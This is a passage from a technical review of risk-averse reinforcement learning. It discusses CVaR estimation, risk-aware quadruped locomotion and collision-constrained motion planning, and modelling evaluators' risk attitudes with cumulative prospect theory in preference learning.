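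*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies optimistic exploration to problems with a cost separate from the reward. Its cost critic is an implicit quantile network, and it estimates CVaR by sampling quantile levels only from the high-cost tail.

### How much data CVaR needs

In 2019 Keramati and colleagues knew of no bound on how much data a distributional method needs to find a good policy. Theory for CVaR has since advanced. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) cites *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, a 2023 paper by Wang, Kallus and Sun. A learner is near-minimax-optimal if, on the hardest tasks of a given size, it does almost as well as any learner could with the same amount of data.

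A simpler calculation shows how the risk level enters. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and one wants the CVaR of a single fixed policy from *n* independent runs. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with *y* at the VaR, the shortfall is nonzero in at most a fraction α of runs and never exceeds 1. Dividing it by α gives a variance of at most 1/α, so the standard error is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}$$

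Reaching a standard error of 0.05 therefore takes at most 4,000 runs at α = 0.1 and 40,000 at α = 0.01. Keramati and colleagues' shift needs more data, because it can raise the CVaR by as much as *c*/(α√*n*). With *c* = 0.5, reducing that maximum to 0.05 takes 10,000 tries of an action at α = 0.1 and a million at α = 0.01. Their optimism therefore fades much more slowly than the tail estimate improves, and the difference grows as α falls and the robot becomes more cautious.

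## CVaR in robots

CVaR averages the worst outcomes caused by whatever the designer treats as random. For a robot, that can be noise in its sensors and motors, the physics of a simulator, the ground ahead or the movements of other people. The formula is the same, but the meaning of "the worst tenth of outcomes" depends on which of these the designer chooses.

### What the tail ranges over

Suppose a walking robot earns a return of 10 on a normal run and −100 if it falls. In one fleet, every robot falls in 10% of its runs. In another, one robot in ten has a weak knee and falls every time, while the rest never fall. Pooled over all runs, the two fleets have the same distribution of returns, so both have a CVaR of −100 at α = 0.1. But the owner of a robot in the first fleet will see it fall in about one run in ten, while nine out of ten owners in the second fleet will never see a fall.

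Training in simulation often produces the second kind of tail. Developers don't know the physical robot's exact mass, friction or motor strength, so they vary these values from run to run, a practice called domain randomisation. The physical robot has only one set of values, so a CVaR over the randomised runs guards largely against wrong guesses about them.

*STEP* (2021) describes a planner for caves, rubble and wilderness that uses CVaR to assess the risk of crossing uncertain terrain. Its developers tested it on wheeled and legged robots. If the robot's map leaves it unclear whether a slope will hold, a closer look may settle the question. When a robot moves among people, its model of how they behave is also uncertain. *Risk-aware motion planning for automated vehicle among human-driven cars* (2019) uses a CVaR objective because real drivers may not match the model learned from data, and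 tests it in simulation.

Optimising CVaR over simulated conditions protects a policy only against conditions that the simulator contains. The adversary in CVaR's dual form can make a simulated outcome more likely but cannot add a new one. If no simulated floor is icy, even a very small α will not train the policy for ice. Extra care on the slipperiest simulated floors may also help on ice, but this would have to be tested.

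### One walking policy with a risk setting

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal whose operator can change the risk setting while the robot walks. They added a quantile critic to PPO and used a risk-adjusted value Ṽ of each state, in place of the mean, to judge actions:

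$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,\tilde V(s_{t+1}) - \tilde V(s_t)$$

This adjusts for risk afresh in every state, so it does not in general maximise the CVaR of the whole run.

Schneider and colleagues tried two risk measures, CVaR and the Wang metric, which gives more weight to low quantiles without ignoring the high ones. If returns are normally distributed, the Wang metric equals the mean minus *b* standard deviations, where *b* is the risk setting. The most cautious setting in training, *b* = 1.5, is then about as cautious as CVaR at α = 0.17. In simulation, CVaR did worst of the variants. They suspect that ignoring part of the distribution made training less stable, but they trained each variant only once. They used the Wang metric on the physical robot, so the hardware results support an adjustable risk setting more than CVaR itself.

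On a simulated obstacle course, the cautious setting took the robot safely down 25 cm stairs on every attempt, but the robot refused to climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. With the bold setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on the stairs in most attempts. The hardware test had 45 tries, in which an operator commanded ANYmal to walk up a step at 1.2 m/s. Each cell shows how often the robot refused, tried and failed, or succeeded:

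| Setting | 27 cm step | 41 cm step |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 refused, 4 failed, 2 succeeded | 6 refused, 1 failed |
| Neutral | 1 refused, 6 failed, 1 succeeded | 7 failed |
| Bold | 3 failed, 5 succeeded | 7 failed |

These counts follow from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting on the low step and seven on the high step. The paper's text instead gives seven for the low step and eight for the high step.

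Caution clearly helped on the high step, which the robot never climbed. On the low step, the bold setting had the most successes and the fewest failures, so hesitating may be worse there than committing to the climb. However, the samples are small. If the cautious and bold settings were equally good at climbing, there would still be about a one in six chance of their seven successes being split at least this strongly towards the bold one.

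The operator has to know when to change the setting. Shi, Bai and colleagues automate this choice in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023). They measure the spread between the quartiles of the predicted returns, treat a wide spread as a sign of risky surroundings, and switch policy accordingly.

### A family of policies and a bandit

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, train a separate policy for each risk level and choose among them after deployment. Like CPPO, their method maximises the mean return while requiring the CVaR of the return to be at least β. The first of their two main changes to CPPO is to clip the penalty on bad runs so that one terrible run cannot cause a huge update. As printed, their formula removes the penalty once a bad action has become much more likely.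 PPO's clipping normally limits how far an update can make a bad action less likely, but this formula does not.

The second change lets them estimate returns without waiting for each run to end. They cut each run off after *T* steps and add the critic's estimate of the rest:

$$\tilde X = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V(s_T)$$

This makes training with thousands of robots in parallel much faster. However, *V* is a mean, so it averages bad outcomes after step *T* with good ones. If a gait is usually stable but sometimes fails after step *T*, the estimate understates its tail risk.

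The limit β also changes during training, to 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the current VaR. Because VaR is never below CVaR, this constraint, like CPPO's, acts as a standing penalty on bad runs. The multiplier λ tends to rise to its cap, so the cap probably also affects how cautious the policy becomes.

Zeng and Dixit trained with 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground, which took about 15 minutes on one workstation. They randomised the gain and damping of the joints and added noise to the observations. At α = 0.25, they compared their method with PPO, CPPO, return capping and Schneider and colleagues' method, with ten training runs each. Their method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached about the same mean return. CPPO was unstable and slower to converge, and the two methods that maximise CVaR directly learned less from successful runs. The comparison measured mean return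 in the training environment, so it does not show which method had the best CVaR.

They then tested policies with five risk levels, from 0.05 to 0.75, and a PPO policy in eight simulated settings that differed from training:

| Setting | Change | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian | drifting noise in the velocity readings | α = 0.05 |
| Delay | joint commands arrive 0.05 s late | α = 0.05 |
| Rough | height differences of up to 10 cm | small α |
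| Push | a random shove every 5 s | small α |
| Friction | friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | α = 0.25 |
| Jitter | old observations replace 60% of new ones | α = 0.25 |
| Gain | joint gain between 10 and 50 | PPO |
| Incline | a 20-degree slope | PPO |

Zeng and Dixit claim in their abstract nearly twice the mean and tail performance of baselines in unseen environments. The claim holds only in the Brownian and Delay settings, and PPO was the only baseline in this test. They attribute PPO's lead in the last two settings to how close those settings are to training. This explanation is doubtful for Gain, because its test range is eight times as wide as the training range of 22 to 27. Still, caution learned on flat ground carried over to rough ground and shoves, neither of which was in the simulator.

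#### Tests on a Unitree Go2

Zeng and Dixit ran three of the policies on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The grass test used turf with 11 cm soft cones hidden underneath, and a trial succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. Each cell shows the success rate, the average time and the reward per second. The time is how long the robot took to finish, except on grass, where it is how long it stayed up.

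| Ground | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100%, 18.0 s, 1.05 | 100%, 15.0 s, 1.31 | 100%, 12.0 s, 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55%, 19.0 s, 0.95 | 70%, 12.5 s, 1.32 | 30%, 7.4 s, 1.18 |
| Grass | 85%, 77.0 s, 1.01 | 60%, 59.2 s, 1.14 | 55%, 64.2 s, 1.09 |

They report 15 trials per policy on each surface, but rates such as 55% and 70% are impossible with 15 trials and fit 20.

On flat ground, where every policy succeeded, the most cautious policy (α = 0.05) took 50% longer than PPO and earned 22% less reward per second. The policy at α = 0.25 took 25% longer and earned only 3% less. On the ramp, the policy at α = 0.05 failed to climb in 30% of trials. It fell or failed in other ways in another 15%, the lowest such rate of the three policies. Whether it did better on the ramp than the policy at α = 0.25 therefore depends on how harmful failing to climb is compared with falling.

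The last part of the method chooses among the policies without any information about the ground. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. After each episode, this one computes an optimistic score for every policy *k* and runs the policy with the highest score next:

$$U_k = \hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma_k^2 \ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}} + \frac{3R\,\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}$$

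Here μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, *N* is the number of times the policy has run, *R* is the range of possible returns, and δ<sub>e</sub> is an error probability that shrinks with each episode. A policy that has run only a few times gets a large bonus, so the algorithm tries it again before rejecting it.

In seven trials on each surface, the bandit settled on PPO on flat ground and on α = 0.25 on the ramp within about two minutes. On grass it split its choices between α = 0.25 and PPO and dropped α = 0.05, which had by far the highest success rate there. The bandit maximises the mean reward, so it undoes the caution that the CVaR constraint added in training. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that it does not account for risk during execution. The robot may also have to fall several times before the bandit stops choosing a bad policy. After 1,250 time steps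 on the ramp, the bandit was still choosing PPO in more than half of cases, although PPO fails there 70% of the time.

### Limits on collision risk in motion planning

A learned policy has its caution built in before deployment, whereas a planner can impose a risk limit while the robot moves. A receding-horizon planner, also called model predictive control, plans a short way ahead, carries out the first control, observes the result and plans again. To limit the risk of collision, let *d* be how far the robot intrudes into the zone around an obstacle, with *d* = 0 if it stays outside. The planner then minimises travel cost subject to

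$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(-d) \ge -\delta$$

at every planned step. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, build their measure of safety in this way, from CVaR and the distance to a set.

The tolerance δ matters as much as α. Since *d* is never negative, a tolerance of zero rules out every possible intrusion, whatever the value of α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 5 cm, the planner can accept a 1% chance of a 50 cm intrusion or a 10% chance of a 5 cm one.

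Solving such a problem several times a second is difficult. Hakobyan, Kim and Yang (2019), in *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control Using CVaR-Constrained Optimization*, first compute a rough path with RRT*, an algorithm that grows a tree of possible paths through randomly sampled points. A receding-horizon controller then follows the path under CVaR limits. They describe the controller's problem as three nested levels of optimisation. To make it tractable, they rewrite the CVaR constraints, replace expectations with sample averages and solve a mixed-integer convex program. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor.

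The accuracy of the CVaR also depends on how well the robot predicts where the obstacles will go. *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021) therefore computes the CVaR for the worst distribution close to the learned one. Unlike a smaller α, this can protect against movements to which the learned model assigns zero probability, but it makes the problem harder to solve. *Wasserstein distributionally robust risk-constrained iterative MPC for motion planning* (2023) reports that an earlier planner of this type became computationally cumbersome as the robot repeated its task, and proposes faster approximations.

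Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022) allow CVaR and other coherent risk measures as the constraint. They prove that, for discrete distributions, their planner finishes its task in finite time. Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022), in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoid simplifying the robot's dynamics. They simulate many trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor and estimate the CVaR from them, up to 80 times a second. In simulated and physical tests of aggressive driving among obstacles, their controller had significantly fewer collisions than the risk-neutral version and about the same lap time.

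### CVaR barrier functions

Barrier functions reduce the planning problem to a single step. A barrier function *h* is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot walking towards a wall, *h* can be the remaining distance. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, require that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(h(s_{t+1})\big) \ge \kappa\,h(s_t)$$

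for some κ between 0 and 1. In the worst fraction α of next steps, the robot must on average keep at least a share κ of its present margin. The constraint works as a filter on an existing controller, replacing each proposed control with the nearest one that satisfies it.

Suppose κ = 0.5 and the robot overshoots its intended step by 20 cm in 5% of cases. At α = 0.1, the average overshoot in the worst tenth of cases is 10 cm, so at a distance *h* from the wall the robot may step forward by at most 0.5*h* − 10 cm. It stops 20 cm from the wall, and a single overshoot on the way cannot carry it past the wall. A risk-neutral filter allows only for the mean overshoot of 1 cm, so it lets the robot come within 2 cm of the wall, where an overshoot would cause a collision.

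Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the constraint holds at every step and the robot starts in a safe state, the nested CVaR of *h* never becomes negative. The proof uses monotonicity and positive homogeneity, two of the axioms for coherent measures. Even with this guarantee, the robot can still leave the safe region. From a safe state, the constraint limits the probability of leaving at the next step to α. Over 20 steps at α = 0.1, it permits a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of leaving at least once.

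Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, apply the method to a robot moving through a crowd. At each step, with ū as the proposed control, they solve

$$\min_{u,\,y_1,\dots,y_N} \|u-\bar u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{j=1}^{L} p_j\,\big(y_i - h_{ij}(u)\big)^+ \ge \kappa_i\,h_i \quad\text{for every obstacle } i$$

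Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the current margin to obstacle *i*, and *h*<sub>ij</sub>(*u*) is the next margin if the obstacle's movement contains the *j*-th sample of noise, which has probability *p*<sub>j</sub>. The left side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and the solver finds *y* together with the control.

The main approximation is to replace all possible movements with *L* samples. If the samples are equally likely and α is below 1/*L*, the CVaR is the worst sample, so lowering α further has no effect. The planner also looks only one step ahead. Each obstacle has its own constraint, so with five obstacles at α = 0.1, the permitted chance of hitting at least one at the next step can reach 50%. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this by applying CVaR to the smallest margin over all obstacles.

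The paper's formula for CVaR has a misprint, so anyone who implements it will get the average of the best outcomes instead of the worst. The misprint also makes the problem look harder than it is. The paper uses a method for nonconvex problems that finds only local solutions, but the problem is convex with the correct formula, linear dynamics and a linear *h*.

One test of the filter used a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. Several hours of simulated walking showed how far Cassie deviates from a simple linear model, and these deviations served as the noise. With the original controller, the robot walked into a wall one metre ahead. With the filter at α = 0.999, it stopped at the wall but still crossed the boundary, and at α = 0.1 it kept its distance.

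#### Adapting the risk level

A strict constraint may leave the robot with no permitted control, for instance when people approach from several sides. Wang and colleagues therefore use the smallest α, up to a cap, for which a solution exists. They find it by solving the problem for candidate values in parallel. They also increase the radius of the safety zone around an obstacle by up to 41% when the obstacle and the robot are heading towards each other.

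Their simulated test had five moving obstacles that did not avoid the robot, in 120 different arrangements:

| Method | Reached the goal | Ran out of permitted controls | Collided | Time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive α, enlarged zone | 91.7% | 0% | 5.8% | 13.1 s |
| α = 0.01, ordinary zone | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0% | 9.6 s |
| α = 0.99, ordinary zone | 57.5% | 31.7% | 10.8% | 9.2 s |
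| Worst-case constraint | 26.7% | 73.3% | 0% | 8.2 s |
| CrowdNav++, a learned policy | 83.3% | does not apply | 16.7% | 8.5 s |

At α = 0.01, the robot reached the goal in only one of 120 arrangements. It had no collisions, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a physical robot that runs out of permitted controls still has to do something. Much of the improvement came from the larger zone. With α still fixed at 0.01, it raised the success rate to 68.1%, with collisions in 0.7% of runs. Adapting α then removed the remaining dead ends, but the collision rate rose to 5.8%.

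Wang and colleagues set the basic cap on α at 0.5 and allow higher values with the enlarged zone. At 0.5, the constraint permits a collision probability of up to one half in each 0.1-second step. The measured collision rate is far lower, but that result comes from the simulated crowd and does not follow from the theorem.

### When the physics is uncertain

In the two fleets described earlier, CVaR over all runs doesn't separate bad luck from a bad robot. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019) use this pooled CVaR in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*. They draw the robot's torso mass, the ground friction and similar values from a distribution, and take the worst tenth of returns over the physics and the noise together. Their policies consist of options, or skills that last several steps, such as jumping onto a box, and a higher-level policy that chooses among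 them.

One study extended Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 method to maximise the mean return under a CVaR limit. It compared the new method with training for the mean, training for the worst physics and training only on the worst 10% of runs. The tests used three simulated robots with two distributions of physics each, and 36 training runs per method. The limit in each of the six settings was the best CVaR that any of the three other methods had reached. On average, the new method met this limit in all six settings, and its mean return was higher than with the two worst-case methods. In practice, though, a designer would not have results from three other trained methods to set the limit.

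Hiraoka and colleagues derive the gradient for an averaged simulator, in which the physics is in effect redrawn at every step. Redrawing this often can hide the tail of bad runs that CVaR is meant to capture. If the ground is slippery with probability 0.1 and the simulator redraws it at each of 100 steps, almost every run has around ten slippery steps. If it draws the ground once per run, one run in ten is slippery throughout. Hiraoka and colleagues mention drawing the values once per run as an alternative implementation, which is closer to a physical robot on a particular floor.

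Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR only to ignorance about the physics. The robot keeps a posterior distribution over possible models θ, which narrows as data arrive, and the value of a state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\theta}\Big[\, r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,E_\theta[V(s')]\Big]$$

The expectation averages each model's return over the randomness between runs, and CVaR then averages these means over the worst models. In the fleet where every robot slips in 10% of its runs, every robot has a mean return of −1, so the CVaR over robots is also −1, compared with −100 in the fleet with weak knees.

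Wang and Zhou prove that for a fixed policy this value lies below the true one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of recorded transitions. At α = 0.1, each step adds a penalty of about 1.75γ standard errors, where the standard error is the spread of the next state's value divided by the square root of the number of observations in the current state. With a spread of 20 and γ = 0.95, the penalty is about 3.3 after 100 observations and 0.33 after 10,000. The penalties add up because the recursion applies CVaR again at every step. If every state had the same penalty, the total would be 20 times the penalty for one step.

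This form of caution disappears once the robot has enough data to estimate the risk accurately. Suppose route A returns −100 in 5% of trips and 10 in the rest. At α = 0.1, the cautious estimate of the route's mean stays below 3, the value of the safe route B, until the robot has records of about 790 trips on route A. After that it takes route A, even though one trip in twenty still ends in a collision. The CVaR of the return itself remains −45 however much data the robot has. The Bayesian form therefore suits a designer who distrusts the model but is willing to accept a known risk.

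### Choosing α and measuring rare failures

None of these researchers derive α from a tolerable rate of harm. Hiraoka and colleagues set it to 0.1, Ahmadi and colleagues use 0.1 in one test and 0.5 in two others, and Zeng and Dixit train at several levels and compare the results. The levels are also not comparable between papers, because 0.1 may refer to a tenth of whole runs, of possible robots, or of possible outcomes in the next tenth of a second.

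Zeng and Dixit's approach of training several policies and testing them on the intended ground seems the most practical, since the best CVaR level varied between surfaces. The choice of policy should then depend on how harmful a fall is compared with a refusal or a delay.

Testing tail risk on a physical robot takes many trials. With 20 trials, the worst 5% is a single run, so the measured CVaR at α = 0.05 would be the worst return. Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Zeng and Dixit report a CVaR for the physical robot. Twenty trials without a fall are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a fall rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a fall, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. At 80 seconds per trial, as in Zeng and Dixit's trials on grass, 3,000 trials would take about 67 hours of walking for each policy.

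Hidden cones and high steps make failures common, so fewer trials are needed to estimate failure rates. Those rates can rank policies on that terrain, but predicting how often a robot will fall in ordinary use also requires knowing how often it will encounter such terrain.

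## How human evaluators weigh risk, and how to model it

All the methods described so far use a reward written by a designer. This reward is hard to write for some behaviour, such as how closely a robot may pass people in a corridor, so researchers learn it from evaluators, who compare, rate or demonstrate behaviour. Evaluators' own attitudes to risk affect their responses. A CVaR objective makes the robot cautious, whereas a model of human risk attitudes helps the learner infer what evaluators value from their choices.

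### Turning comparisons into a reward

In the most common setup, an evaluator sees two behaviours, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the difference between their values into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(V(A) - V(B))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two values are equal, the evaluator picks each behaviour half the time. The constant β describes how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies this as the binary logit model, which economists use for choices between two options. The learner fits the model by maximum likelihood, finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two values, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change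 them.

Suppose that β = 0.1 and evaluators compare recordings of the delivery robot. A successful trip on route A is worth 10 and a trip on route B is worth 3, so they pick the trip on A in 67% of comparisons. They pick a recording of a collision, worth −100, over a trip on B about once in 30,000 comparisons. If a collision were worth −130, they would do so about once in 600,000. The learner can therefore infer quickly that collisions are bad, but cannot determine how bad from any realistic number of comparisons. The exact value matters for choosing a route because, if 5% of trips on route A end in a collision, A has the higher mean only if a collision is worth more than −130.

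### Where expected utility enters

One way to learn the figure is to ask about the routes themselves. Would the evaluator rather have the robot take a route with a 5% chance of a collision, or the slower one without? Route A now has several possible outcomes, and the learner needs a rule for combining them into one value. The usual rule is expected utility, which weights the reward of each outcome *o*<sub>i</sub> by its probability:

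$$V_{\mathrm{EU}}(A) = \sum_i p_i\, r(o_i)$$

Under this rule, an evaluator who consistently prefers route B must consider a collision worse than −130. This inference is valid only if the evaluator weights outcomes by their probabilities.

The rule evaluators use to weigh risk hardly matters for recordings of finished trips. Each recording has a single outcome with probability 1, so there are no small probabilities for an evaluator to exaggerate. An evaluator who feels losses more strongly than gains still ranks the outcomes in the same order, although the learned penalty for a loss may be larger.

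The exception is that people sometimes judge the decision instead of the result, for instance when a robot speeds past a child and happens not to touch her. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) describes a model in which evaluators compare behaviours by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best available action in expected return. A lucky trip and a collision on route A then get the same score, because the robot made the same choice. But the score depends on an expectation over what might have happened, so the evaluator's attitude to risk matters again, even for finished trips.

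### Cumulative prospect theory

Expected utility poorly describes how people choose under risk. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed cumulative prospect theory (CPT) as a replacement. CPT is a descriptive theory, meant to predict people's choices rather than prescribe them.

In CPT, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point *x*₀, such as the result they expected. A value function then converts each gain or loss *x* into a subjective value:

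$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{b} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With exponents below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values from the 1992 paper as *a* = *b* = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values and a reference point of 0, a return of 10 has a subjective value of 7.59, and a return of −100 has one of −129.5.

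People also distort probabilities, overweighting small ones and underweighting large ones. Tung and colleagues use a formula by Prelec for this:

$$w(p) = \exp\big(-(-\ln p)^{g}\big)$$

Their parameters are *g* = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a loss then counts as 11.9%, and a 95% chance of a gain counts as 84.9%.

It would be a mistake to apply this formula to every outcome separately. A 10% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.19, but ten slightly different gains with a 1% chance each would have a total weight of 0.79. Tversky and Kahneman therefore distort cumulative probabilities, starting from the extremes. The decision weight of an outcome is

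$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} w^{+}\big(P(X \ge x_i)\big) - w^{+}\big(P(X > x_i)\big) & \text{for gains} \\ w^{-}\big(P(X \le x_i)\big) - w^{-}\big(P(X < x_i)\big) & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

and the value of the whole gamble is

$$V_{\mathrm{CPT}}(X) = \sum_i \pi_i\, v(x_i - x_0)$$

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die. The player wins the number rolled, in dollars, if it is even and pays it if it is odd. The chance of winning 6 is 1/6, so its weight is *w*⁺(1/6), or 0.24 with the parameters above. The chance of winning at least 4 is 1/3, so the weight of a 4 is *w*⁺(1/3) − *w*⁺(1/6), or 0.11. A 2 has a weight of 0.10. All three numbers are equally likely, but the largest gain has more than twice the weight of either of the others.

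#### The collision route under CPT

With the reference point at 0, the value of route A is

$$0.849 \times 7.59 \;-\; 0.119 \times 129.5 \;\approx\; -8.9$$

(The weights add up to 0.968. They need not add up to 1 when a gamble mixes gains and losses, because the theory weights the two separately.) Route B has a value of *v*(3) = 2.6, so this evaluator strongly prefers it, although route A has the higher mean. The evaluator would accept a sure loss of about 4.8 to avoid route A.

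Loss aversion or distorted probabilities alone would be enough to produce this preference for route B. With loss aversion but undistorted probabilities, route A has a value of 0.7 and route B has a value of 2.6. With distorted probabilities but unchanged returns, the values are −3.4 for route A and 3 for route B.

The reference point affects how strong the preference is, even when the returns and probabilities stay the same. If the evaluator takes a successful fast delivery for granted, the reference point is 10 and route B's return of 3 is a loss. The values are then −16.7 for A and −12.5 for B, so the gap shrinks from 11.5 to 4.2.

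#### How CPT differs from CVaR

CVaR also weights outcomes by rank. Starting from the worst outcome, it replaces the cumulative probability *p* with *p*/α, up to a maximum of 1. But it has no reference point, and it always moves weight towards the worst outcomes. CPT can also move weight towards the best outcome, so it can model people who seek risk in some situations and avoid it in others. In the table below, the third column gives the certain return that has the same CPT value as the gamble.

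| Gamble | Mean | Equivalent certain return | CPT evaluator prefers | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 100 | 90 | 75.0 | the mean for certain | 50 |
| 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 15.1 | the gamble | 0 |
| 10% chance of −100 | −10 | −13.3 | the mean for certain | −50 |
| 90% chance of −100 | −90 | −78.6 | the gamble | −100 |

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments confirmed this fourfold pattern. A robot that maximises CVaR at any α below 1 would choose a gamble's mean for certain over the gamble itself in all four cases. A single CVaR level, such as α ≈ 0.37 for route A, can match a CPT evaluator on one gamble but not on the whole pattern.

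### What goes wrong when the learner assumes expected utility

Suppose the evaluator follows CPT and β is again 0.1. The evaluator then picks route B over route A in 76% of comparisons. If a learner fits an expected-utility model to these choices, with the values of successful trips on both routes fixed at their true values, it can match the 76% only by changing the value of a collision. The fitted value is about −361, whereas the evaluator's own value is −100.

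The error can lead the robot to choose wrongly when the probabilities change. If it later has to choose between a certain collision and another certain loss of 200, it will take the loss of 200, although the evaluator would prefer the collision. Such a reward also already includes some of the evaluator's caution, so a CVaR objective would add more caution on top of it.

Tung and colleagues tested for this error in simulated social navigation. A robot moved among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, and chose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of each run: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress to the goal, path smoothness and number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with the largest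 weights on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25).

Synthetic evaluators then compared pairs of actions. One kind followed expected utility, another followed CPT with the 1992 parameters, and a third had stronger distortions, with exponents of 0.8, λ = 3 and *g* = 0.5. Two learners fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. The first assumed expected utility and estimated only the reward weights, while the second assumed CPT and estimated the reward weights and the risk parameters together.

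Tung and colleagues measured regret on new scenes, the difference in value between the action the evaluator would have chosen and the action the learned model chose. Averaged over five random seeds, the learner whose assumption matched the evaluator had the lower regret in each case. The CPT learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons from CPT evaluators, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. When evaluators followed expected utility, the CPT learner did worse than the expected-utility learner, even though expected utility is a special case of CPT. Tung and colleagues attribute this to CPT's extra parameters, which make learning less efficient.

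Because no people took part, this result shows only what happens if evaluators follow CPT, not whether they do. Tung and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and leave tests with human subjects to future work. Their synthetic evaluators also take in all 50 simulated runs of each action, whereas a person would need a summary, and how it is presented might change their answer. Fifty runs can also miss rare events. If an action causes a collision in 1% of runs, about 60% of 50-run samples contain no collision.

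Fitting reward weights and risk parameters together raises another problem, because different combinations can produce the same choices. A collision worth −100 to an evaluator with λ = 2.25 has the same subjective value as a collision worth −251 to an evaluator with λ = 1. If collisions are the only losses in the data, no number of comparisons can distinguish these two evaluators. The learner needs other kinds of losses to compare with a collision. Low regret does not prove that the learner has found the right combination, since a wrong one may lead to the same actions. Tung and colleagues suggest that a CPT learner can separate what people value from how they weigh risk, but they report only regret, not the recovered weights.

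### Do people choose this way around robots?

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) compares the two assumptions on human choices. The baseline, the noisy rational model, gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected reward. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with expected utility. The alternative replaces the expected reward with the CPT value, using Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula and scaling the weights to sum to 1.

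In an online study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and cost them a smaller or larger expected amount, depending on the condition. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. Some questions gave the probability, others gave only the record of earlier cars (19 of 380 had met a red light), and others gave no figure. In half of the questions, participants had eight seconds to decide.

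Most people stopped in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating had the higher expected reward. They were not choosing at random, because when the expected rewards were far apart, participants chose the better option 93% of the time. The noisy rational and CPT models matched the choices about equally well when the chance of a red light was 95%, but only CPT matched them at 5%. The noisy rational model can never predict that a majority will choose the option with the lower expected reward, since the closest it can get is an even split.

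In the second task, people built a tower from cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an expected score of 21. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower, and the ten people in the laboratory chose it in 75% of the recorded trials. The robot that used CPT predicted this choice and reached for a different cup. Participants finished sooner with this robot than with the noisy rational one, its arm travelled a shorter distance, and they rated the collaboration as more efficient.

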